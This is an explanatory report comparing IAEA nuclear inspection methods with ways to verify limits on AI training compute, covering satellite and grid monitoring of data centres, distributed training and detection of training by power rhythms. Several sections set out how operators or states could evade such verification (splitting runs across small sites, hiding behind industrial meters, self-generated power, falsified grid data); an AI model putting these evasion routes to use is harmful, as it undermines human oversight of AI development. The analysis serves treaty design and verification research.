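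After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq could not carry out their usual checks at a nuclear facility that bombing had destroyed, so they wiped objects from the ruins with cotton cloths (Dixit, *Swipe check*, 2016). The cloths picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) reports that some samples from Iraq contained uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, a method experts had thought nobody still used. After further inspections and analyses, Iraq disclosed its enrichment programme.

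The IAEA adopted environmental sampling as an inspection measure in 1996. Standard agreements allow inspectors to take samples only at or around declared facilities, which is little help against a programme like Iraq's. Since 1997 the IAEA has also offered states a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report much more about its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit and sample other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. By 2021 the agency had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

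### What a particle shows

Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235 and nearly all the others are uranium-238. Ordinary chemical processing hardly changes this ratio, but enrichment and time in a reactor do. Cleaning a room may remove most of the uranium particles, but it doesn't change the isotopes in those that remain.

An inspector wipes a surface with a 10-by-10-centimetre cotton square and seals it in a bag. At the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, or at one of its partner laboratories, an instrument can measure the uranium-235 and uranium-238 in individual particles. One automated measurement may cover several thousand particles. Laboratories also dissolve whole swipes to get an average, which is more sensitive but can hide unusual particles. If one particle in a thousand is 90% uranium-235 and the rest are natural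 uranium of the same size, the average rises only from 0.72% to 0.81%.

Analysts can also work out when someone last purified a sample of plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1,

where t is the number of years since purification. (The formula ignores the much slower decay of the americium itself.) The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A particle one micrometre across contains only some ten billion plutonium atoms, but that is enough for this measurement.

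Environmental sampling is mainly an on-site method. The IAEA can also sample soil, water and plants, but traces become very dilute away from their source. The agency therefore concentrated on swipes taken inside buildings that its inspectors could already enter.

### North Korea, 1992

On 4 May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. It claimed to have separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, in a plant at Yongbyon. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for a bomb.

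Inspectors took swipes inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium. The americium in these samples pointed to separate rounds of work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. By the formula above, plutonium from those years would have had americium ratios of about 16%, 10% and 5% in 1992, far enough apart to distinguish.

The waste contradicted the declaration too. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the same share of plutonium-240. The shares differed in the North Korean samples. North Korea suggested that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box results.

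The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same for a gram as for a kilogram. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the agency could not rule out "grams or kilograms" of additional plutonium. Albright's upper estimate, which also drew on intelligence, was 6 to 13 kg, or about one significant quantity.

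The IAEA wanted samples from two sites in North Korea that it believed held nuclear waste. American satellite photographs taken over many years showed both sites before and after they were camouflaged. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen only a one-storey building under military control. North Korea refused further access and announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. Inspectors knew from the photographs where to look, but they needed to get inside to establish what was there.

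### Iran, 2003

Between March and June 2003, IAEA inspectors took baseline samples at Natanz, a new Iranian enrichment plant. Iran said it had not yet brought any nuclear material into the plant and had never enriched uranium. On 11 June the agency told Iran that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

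In August, Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. This was possible, but it was hard to reconcile with Iran's earlier claim that it had developed its programme from public information and its own work. That same month, officials said that Iran had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

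Inspectors had also asked to sample a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused in July and agreed in August. By then the premises had changed considerably since the inspectors' first visit in March, and the IAEA warned that this might affect the results. The IAEA reported that November, in a second document with the same title, that the samples nevertheless contained enriched particles. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had earlier claimed to have lost through leaking valves.

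Iran's explanation for the highly enriched particles was at least partly right. In May 2005 another country gave the IAEA some centrifuge parts, and that September the agency reported that swipes from them tended "on balance" to support a foreign origin for most of these particles. In 2006, the IAEA was still investigating the origin of the remaining highly enriched particles and of the low-enriched ones. It had also found no nuclear traces at the places abroad where suppliers were said to have stored the parts. New owners had since renovated those places, and the parts had mostly stayed in their packaging.

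A particle can prove that enriched uranium was once on a surface, but not who enriched it or where. Dust can also disappear, although alterations to the Kalaye workshop left some behind. Swipe samples taken there in 2003 helped expose tests that had ended in 2002. Measuring the workshop's heat or electricity use in 2003 could not have revealed those tests.

### What a data centre looks like from above

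A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. The 100,000-chip site from the earlier example has to remove about 160 MW of heat continuously, which takes a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Before the site can operate, builders clear land, put up large halls and connect a substation, and trucks deliver transformers, generators, chillers and chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. For the number of data centres worldwide they rely on a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which has a confidence level of only 70% for sites above 10 MW and is probably an undercount:

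| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Other users with a similar load | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, large campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
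| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses, millions in the United States alone | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The machines fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

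The 10 MW threshold rests on thin evidence from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. An inspector would also need to know the program's false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, inspectors would have a thousand false leads to check.

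The threshold also does not apply to an operator who is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Even 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but a state can close its airspace to them, and their pictures still show only the outside of a building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and they expect that even telling data centres from other industrial buildings will be somewhat difficult.

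Infrared images can help to show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and cooling run continuously. This works less well where something else absorbs the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW. They find that infrared imaging would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be easier to detect, since it requires large pressure vessels and specialised cable-laying ships, of which there are about 60. They judge that only a well-resourced state could build such a site, that it would take a great deal of money and time, and that an underground or disguised site on land is a more likely way to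 evade a treaty. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them near a site that is already under suspicion.

### How well outsiders can measure a site

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimates of data centre size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They then count and measure the cooling units, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and work back to the power of the computing equipment (IT power):

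IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. They calculated from this a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted their model to fit the same data. They also give a wider range, with the true IT power within a factor of 1.4 of their estimate 80% of the time. A site they estimate to have 100,000 chips might therefore have between 71,000 and 140,000, even if they identified the type of chip correctly. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform between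 2.2 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations, a wider range than the compute balance gave for the example run.

Analysts can make larger errors by misreading the equipment. They once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Inspectors would need to agree on how to do this if a state disputed their findings.

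Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, who used an earlier version, put its coverage at 15% of all frontier AI chips. The increase is a poor guide to how well the method would find a secret site, because Epoch AI mostly learns of data centres from company announcements, which a secret operator would not make, and from news, permits and other databases. It then uses images to locate and measure the sites.

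### Electricity and purchase records

Utility records complement satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse may still use an unusual amount of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that electricity data is also less sensitive than most intelligence, so states could share it more readily. The largest sites need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images.

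In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) proposes searching a national grid for undeclared data centres using the load factor, which is a customer's average load divided by its peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a data centre that trains models around the clock stays close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

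Heavy industry also runs day and night, so an operator might hide a data centre behind a factory's meter. Parshall considers a site with 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 MW and, on generous assumptions, could train a model with 10^27 operations in two years. If the host has to use at least five times that much power to mask the data centre, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough. They include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit every one. Smaller clusters would have far more possible hosts, which is one reason spreading a run over many sites is a separate problem.

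A search through purchase records starts from the chips instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also use documents from the suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment. But a sales record usually identifies the buyer without showing which building the chips are in. Epoch AI, for instance, knows the owners of far more chips than it has located. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the chips whose owners Epoch AI has not identified, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the size of the example site.

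The number of large sites is more encouraging, because inspectors could visit every known data centre above 10 MW within a few years, even if the building boom since 2023 has doubled Pilz and Heim's upper figure of 1,325. The IAEA has taken samples at more than 450 locations. But as in North Korea, inspectors would need a right to enter undeclared sites, so an AI treaty that relied on satellites to find suspicious sites would need its own version of the Additional Protocol.

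### After the machines stop

A swipe sample can show what a nuclear plant did years ago, even if nobody was monitoring it at the time. A data centre's heat, by contrast, is gone within hours of a shutdown. An inspector may still be able to use old satellite images and electricity bills to establish when the site was built and roughly how much electricity it used, but only if somebody collected them while the machines were running.

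Even with a complete archive, inspectors could not tell what the chips were computing. Isotope ratios differ between reactor fuel and bomb material because different processes produce them, but a megawatt of heat is the same whether the chips trained a language model, served one to customers or forecast the weather. Second-to-second changes in power draw may narrow the possibilities, but detecting them requires much finer measurements than a satellite image or a monthly bill.

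The lasting trace of a training run is the model, which, unlike dust, does not stick to the building. The operator wants to keep the model but can store it on a disk in another country, so finding the data centre may not help an inspector find it. If the inspector obtains the model, its weights may contain traces of the earlier model it came from.

### A large site declared as ordinary cloud computing

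Suppose an operator declares a large site and says it only provides cloud computing to customers. Inspectors can use satellite images to confirm that the site exists and check its approximate size, and the electricity records will match the declaration. The declaration may still be false, because none of this evidence shows what the customers or the operator ran on the chips.

Google's site in Omaha illustrates the difficulty of establishing who uses a data centre, although nobody suspects it of breaking any rule. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, and lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". At 40% utilisation, a site of this size could perform 10^25 operations in a day and a half and 10^26 in about two weeks. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because rental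 agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

Purchase records showing deliveries of AI chips would contradict an operator's claim to have only conventional servers. But they would not prove that the operator was training models, because cloud companies also rent out AI chips, and a customer can use the same chips to train a model or to run one.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors at declared sites because environmental samples can reveal something new even about a plant they know well. In January 2023, they took swipe samples at Fordow, a declared Iranian plant where Iran said it was enriching uranium to no more than 60%. Dawn reported that the samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. At a declared data centre, inspectors would have to make the equivalent discovery using instruments near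 the chips or records of the runs.

### A site with its own power supply

An operator who generates electricity on site does not appear in the utility's records as a large customer. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work. Having a power plant is also not suspicious in itself, since the market-data firm Cleanview lists 59 data centre projects that generate their own electricity.

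Generating power on site does make the site more conspicuous in other ways. A gas plant that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn 400 MW of gas to supply a 160 MW data centre. All of that energy ends up as heat, so the site gives off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power. It also uses about 900,000 cubic metres of gas a day, so it needs a pipeline and a supplier, which keeps its own records. In the United States, operators of gas turbines need air-quality permits, and Cleanview found that these often list the model and capacity of each turbine. The turbines are also visible in satellite images, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI used them as one of six sources for its power estimate.

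These extra signs are most useful when the operator is a private company and the inspector can obtain permits and gas bills. A government that ran the site could withhold both. It could also place the data centre next to a refinery or steel mill with its own power plant, where extra turbines and heat would attract little attention. About half of Parshall's fifty possible host sites already generate their own power, so grid records would be of little use there and inspectors would have to enter the sites.

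## Training spread over many small sites

To keep inspectors from finding a large data centre, an operator could split the training among many small ones. This used to be impractical because chips training one model together had to exchange data constantly, over far faster connections than the internet provides. Newer methods need much less communication. They have lawful uses, so a developer's interest in them isn't suspicious in itself. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), for example, describes them as a way for Europe to train frontier models without needing enough power and chips at a single site.

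In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips. They warn that both could make a run harder to detect and to shut down. An operator with something to hide would presumably avoid decentralised training, since any contributor could tell inspectors about the run.

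### How separate sites train one model

In an ordinary training run, groups of chips process different pieces of text at the same time. After every step they combine their adjustments, so that all of them continue with the same weights. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, combines the adjustments much less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). It works in rounds:

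1. Every site starts with a full copy of the model's current weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, H.
3. Each site works out how much every weight has changed since the round began and sends these changes off.
4. The changes from all sites, averaged, update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from it.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at each of M sites after H steps, the average change is

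Δ = [(θ₁ − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)] ÷ M.

Adding Δ alone to θ would average the sites' models. DiLoCo usually also adds part of the change from earlier rounds, which gives more weight to directions that recur.

Because the sites communicate only once every H steps, traffic between them falls by roughly a factor of H. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) puts the reduction at up to 500-fold for models of up to 10 billion weights. Compression reduces the traffic further. At two bytes per weight, an update to a model with 160 billion weights is 320 GB and would take about seven hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If the operator can compress the update 150-fold, sending it would take about three minutes.

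### Extra computation and limited memory

The savings come with a loss in the quality of the combined model, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). Copies that train alone diverge, and averaging several good models does not always produce a good one. The operator has to compensate with more computation.

Memory is the other constraint. If every site has to hold the full model, small sites can only train a small model. An operator can improve a small model by training it on more text, but each additional operation then achieves less than it would in a larger model. Several sites can instead share one copy, each holding some of its layers, but they then have to exchange data within every training step.

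*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. Its developers trained a model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The models researchers had reported by late 2025 had up to 10 billion weights, about a seventh as many. The Covenant-72B run used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and less than a six-hundredth of the operations in the 100,000-chip example run. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so slow connections barely delayed them.

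### The limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce this, states would have to register and monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task.

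Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number also fits the limits on training compute. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They admit that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the limit might have to come down to eight.

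The two-year estimate assumes that each small cluster works alone. The treaty forbids operators from combining unregistered clusters, but an inspector would have to notice the violation. Robi Rahman, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what a network of combined clusters could achieve.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman assumes that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and that the operator can train for up to 740 days. The time limit is based on the idea that a longer run isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. The 740-day figure applies under a treaty that slows progress. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months, and the operator would need roughly five times as many chips to do the same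 work.

The simulator multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor. The result is the number of operations that would have achieved as much in a single data centre. Training alone between exchanges costs 2–10% and compression about 1%. Averaging many copies costs much more, between 10% and 85%, though Rahman infers from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that this loss shrinks as models grow. A second factor accounts for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive. These are the cheapest networks that the simulator found:

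| Target, in data-centre operations | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations an ideally sized model would need for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

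Breaking the draft treaty's ban would therefore be cheap, and exceeding the EU threshold would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. The scenario in the last row looks much less attractive. Its 75,000 or so chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks if they were in one building. Spread over thousands of sites, they would take about two years and produce a model no better than one trained in a single data centre with a fifth as many operations.

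The original draft treaty limited only computing power. Rahman found that some chips have so much memory for their speed that a site could stay under that limit and still hold a large model. MIRI added the 1,280 GB memory limit for this reason, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Rahman estimates that the memory limit forces an operator to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and makes a run of 10^25 operations about 50% more expensive. The 34-site network in the table would break the memory limit.

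Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The uncertainty is substantial above 10^26 operations. The simulator also assumes that the operator has enough training text and that no site ever falls behind. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss, far better than the 16-fold that the simulator originally assumed. The results for 10^24 and 10^25 operations, which pose the biggest problem for the treaty, need much less extrapolation than the result for 10^26.

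Monitoring internet traffic would not help inspectors much. For a run above 10^25 operations, a site needs less than 40 megabits per second, an ordinary amount of traffic, and encryption hides the content. Rahman also wrote that sites below the registration limit could not be detected by their heat or electricity use. Six months later, Parshall disputed the claim about electricity.

### A small site on its own meter

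Parshall starts with the power needs of 16 H100s, which draw about 16 kW with their servers and about 26 kW once cooling is included. That is roughly the usage of 20 average American households, at 1.2 kW each. The transformer that serves a group of homes is often rated for only 25 to 50 kW, and a house with this hardware would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall therefore rules out homes and looks at the roughly 21 million commercial and industrial electricity meters in the United States.

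Screening by average power consumption alone would leave too many candidates, since about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. The load factor (average load divided by peak load) narrows the list, because few of these buildings run around the clock as a training site does. An operator who ran the chips for only half the day to look like an ordinary business would need twice as many sites.

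Such a check would also flag some buildings that aren't training AI. About 0.8% of buildings in the measured sample mentioned earlier had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, compared with only about 0.002% in a model designed to represent the whole country. For 943,000 buildings, the first rate would mean about 7,000 visits and the second fewer than 20. Both rates come from buildings that average more than 50 kW, so they are only a rough guide to smaller ones, but even 7,000 visits would be feasible.

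The check can use existing equipment in most places. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes. These readings count as remote evidence, although privacy law may restrict access to them.

### Energy balance

An operator might bypass the meter. To find electricity that nobody is paying for, a utility can compare the power entering a line with what its customers' meters record:

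unexplained power = power entering the line − customers' metered power − losses in the line.

This is a material balance applied to the grid, and it has the same weakness. If 2,000 kW enters a line, a 26 kW site accounts for 1.3% of it, so a small error in the estimated losses could hide the site. Sudden changes are easier to spot because a constant error doesn't affect them. Parshall tested this with data from the California Institute of Technology campus, where a 26 kW step was five to seven times the typical background variation but only slightly larger than the biggest ordinary step of the day. A site that was already running when the measurements began would look like part of the losses. Nobody has yet tried the test on a utility's own lines.

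Utilities have used energy balances and similar methods against cannabis growers. By the early 2010s, growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they were operating about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%. New customer meters probably account for most of that reduction, since theft had been declining for several years before the utility began running energy balances on whole lines.

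These successes are encouraging evidence that utilities can find loads of this size, but weaker evidence that they would look for them. Nearly all the growers and cryptocurrency miners in Parshall's examples were stealing power or running a business on a household tariff, so the utility was losing money. A utility has no such reason to investigate a commercial customer who pays the bill. A regulator would have to order the search, and would have to look at load factors, because an energy balance compares electricity supplied with electricity billed and so doesn't reveal customers who pay for what they use.

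### Behind a larger customer's meter

An operator could also place the chips on the premises of a larger electricity customer, whose meter would record the combined load. Checking for unpaid electricity or for a steady load would not work well there, because the electricity is paid for and the host's own consumption masks the steady load of the chips.

If the host must again use at least five times as much power as the chips, the host of a 16-chip site must average about 130 kW. Parshall estimates that this leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. Inspectors could not narrow this down further with grid data, so they would have to choose buildings at random and go in.

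Suppose that N buildings could be hosts, k of them contain a training site, and inspectors visit n different buildings. The chance that they visit any particular building is n ÷ N. All k sites therefore escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

In Parshall's calculation, an operator who is limited only by the speed of the chips would need 131 sites of 16 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in two years. That gives

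n = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300 visits over two years.

The inspectors would visit only about 2% of the possible hosts. But the operator needs all 131 of its sites to stay hidden, so a small chance of discovery at each site means a much larger chance that at least one is found. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 60,000 inspections over the same period.

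The next table gives the number of sites and visits for runs and sites of different sizes, with the visits again spread over two years.

| Operations | Sites of 16 H100s | Sites of 128 H100s | Sites of 2,048 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 sites, 48,200 visits | 2 sites, 16,500 visits | 1 site, 660 visits |
| 10^26 | 131 sites, 5,300 visits | 18 sites, 3,250 visits | 1 site, 660 visits |
| 10^27 | 1,313 sites, 530 visits | 174 sites, 360 visits | 12 sites, 150 visits |

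Larger sites are easier to find because few hosts use enough electricity to conceal them. But inspectors wouldn't know which size to look for, and covering every size would take about 80,000 visits for a run of 10^25 operations, 13,500 for 10^26 and 1,600 for 10^27.

Random inspection therefore works best against the largest runs and worst against small ones. This is a problem for the draft treaty, whose ban starts at 10^24 operations. In Rahman's simulation, two sites are enough for a run of that size, and with k = 2 the formula gives about 182,000 visits over two years, three times as many as OSHA makes. Grid data and random visits could help enforce California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they would be far too slow to enforce the treaty's limit.

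The 131 sites are far fewer than the 4,706 that Rahman calculated for the same number of operations because Parshall used a modified version of the simulator and assumed connections ten times as fast, with no limit on memory. With the treaty's memory limit, the operator would need 298 sites and the inspectors about 2,300 visits. Inspectors would need only about 150 visits if there were 4,706 sites, but they can't count on the operator being so inefficient, so planning for the lower number of sites is safer.

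### What the 5,300 visits take for granted

The calculation assumes that every visit to a building with hidden chips finds them. If only half of these visits succeed, the inspectors need 10,600 visits. They may need even more, because if one inspector misses a well-hidden site, the next probably will too.

It also assumes that a search of the grid data has already found every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Parshall tried a very simple search that flags any customer whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays higher for six months. It missed 17–26% of the sites. Returning the buildings it wrongly cleared to the list of possible hosts roughly doubles the number of visits. If half of the visits also fail, the total reaches about 21,000, which is still well below OSHA's number.

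A site with its own power supply is outside the calculation altogether.

The draft treaty also creates a legal difficulty, because it lets anyone own 16 H100s without registering them. An inspector who finds them has to show that they were part of a larger network, and Rahman acknowledges that this may not be possible. MIRI expects an operator to deny having done anything prohibited, but hopes that evidence at one site would lead inspectors to the others. If it doesn't, an inspector could find several of the 131 sites without establishing that a banned run took place.

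The operator's staff may be a better source of evidence. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one visit a year from a hardware technician, so 131 sites would keep at least one or two people busy. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' employees might also notice something. Any of them could report it, and they might know that the sites belonged together, which a power meter can't show.

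### When the state is the evader

The inspector discussed so far is a government looking for a private operator on its own territory. That government can order utilities to hand over their data and send inspectors into commercial buildings. Parshall's results apply only to this domestic case, in which the inspector can trust the measurements.

A state that was running the hidden sites itself could falsify the grid data before giving it to foreign inspectors. It could use its own buildings and punish employees who talked. Rahman rates several countermeasures separately for private operators and states. The ratings are judgements, not experimental results:

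| Measure | Against a private operator | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that verifies locations | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The rating for inspections seems generous if the inspectors have to choose buildings at random. The United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, according to Rahman. Finding one of 131 sites would take about 2,650 inspections a year, even if the other country had no more possible hosts than the United States. States are unlikely to allow a rival that many inspections, so foreign inspectors would need intelligence pointing to particular buildings.

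*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a country could deliberately undermine the registration of its own chips, and relies on intelligence and short-notice inspections for further assurance. Foreign inspectors might also use sales records from chip suppliers outside the country. These records would have to be almost complete, because 131 sites need only about 2,100 H100s, or 0.01% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. The hidden stock could then grow only if the state had a secret chip factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for frontier chips today.

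## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

Satellite images and monthly electricity bills can show that a site uses a lot of power, but not what it uses the power for. More frequent measurements might show this, because training makes a site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulations to test whether a meter at the edge of the site could detect this rhythm. Other researchers have measured real chips, but with sensors that would have to be inside the building.

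### Why training has a rhythm

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. A chip draws more power while it calculates than while it exchanges data or waits. Since all the chips alternate between these states together, their individual power swings add up to a large swing for the whole site.

Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this pattern in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on power grids, using figures from published measurements. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. In the 100,000-chip example, the servers draw about 128 MW, so the site's power draw would fall and recover by some 38 MW about once a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a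 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) confirms that such swings appear in the power draw of a whole data centre when most of its chips work on one pretraining job.

Serving a finished model to users may also make power draw fluctuate a great deal, but not at one characteristic frequency. Requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step. Separate copies of the model also work independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel.

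### Following a rhythm that wanders

A simple way to look for a rhythm is to calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, averaged over the whole recording, and check for a sharp peak. This works if the rhythm is steady, but in real training the rhythm varies. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the entire run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The fluctuations then spread over many frequencies, and the peak disappears into the background. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test of this type caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 hertz, and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

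Their own detector uses a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal also drifts:

1. Cut a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. In each piece, measure the strength of the fluctuations in 23 narrow frequency slots between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Find the best path through the recording, with one slot per piece. A path gains points for strong slots and loses points for jumping between slots.
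4. Raise an alarm if the best path's average score exceeds a threshold.

If L is the natural logarithm of a slot's strength divided by the median strength in the same piece, the score is

V = (1/36) × [sum of L along the path − number of slots the path moves].

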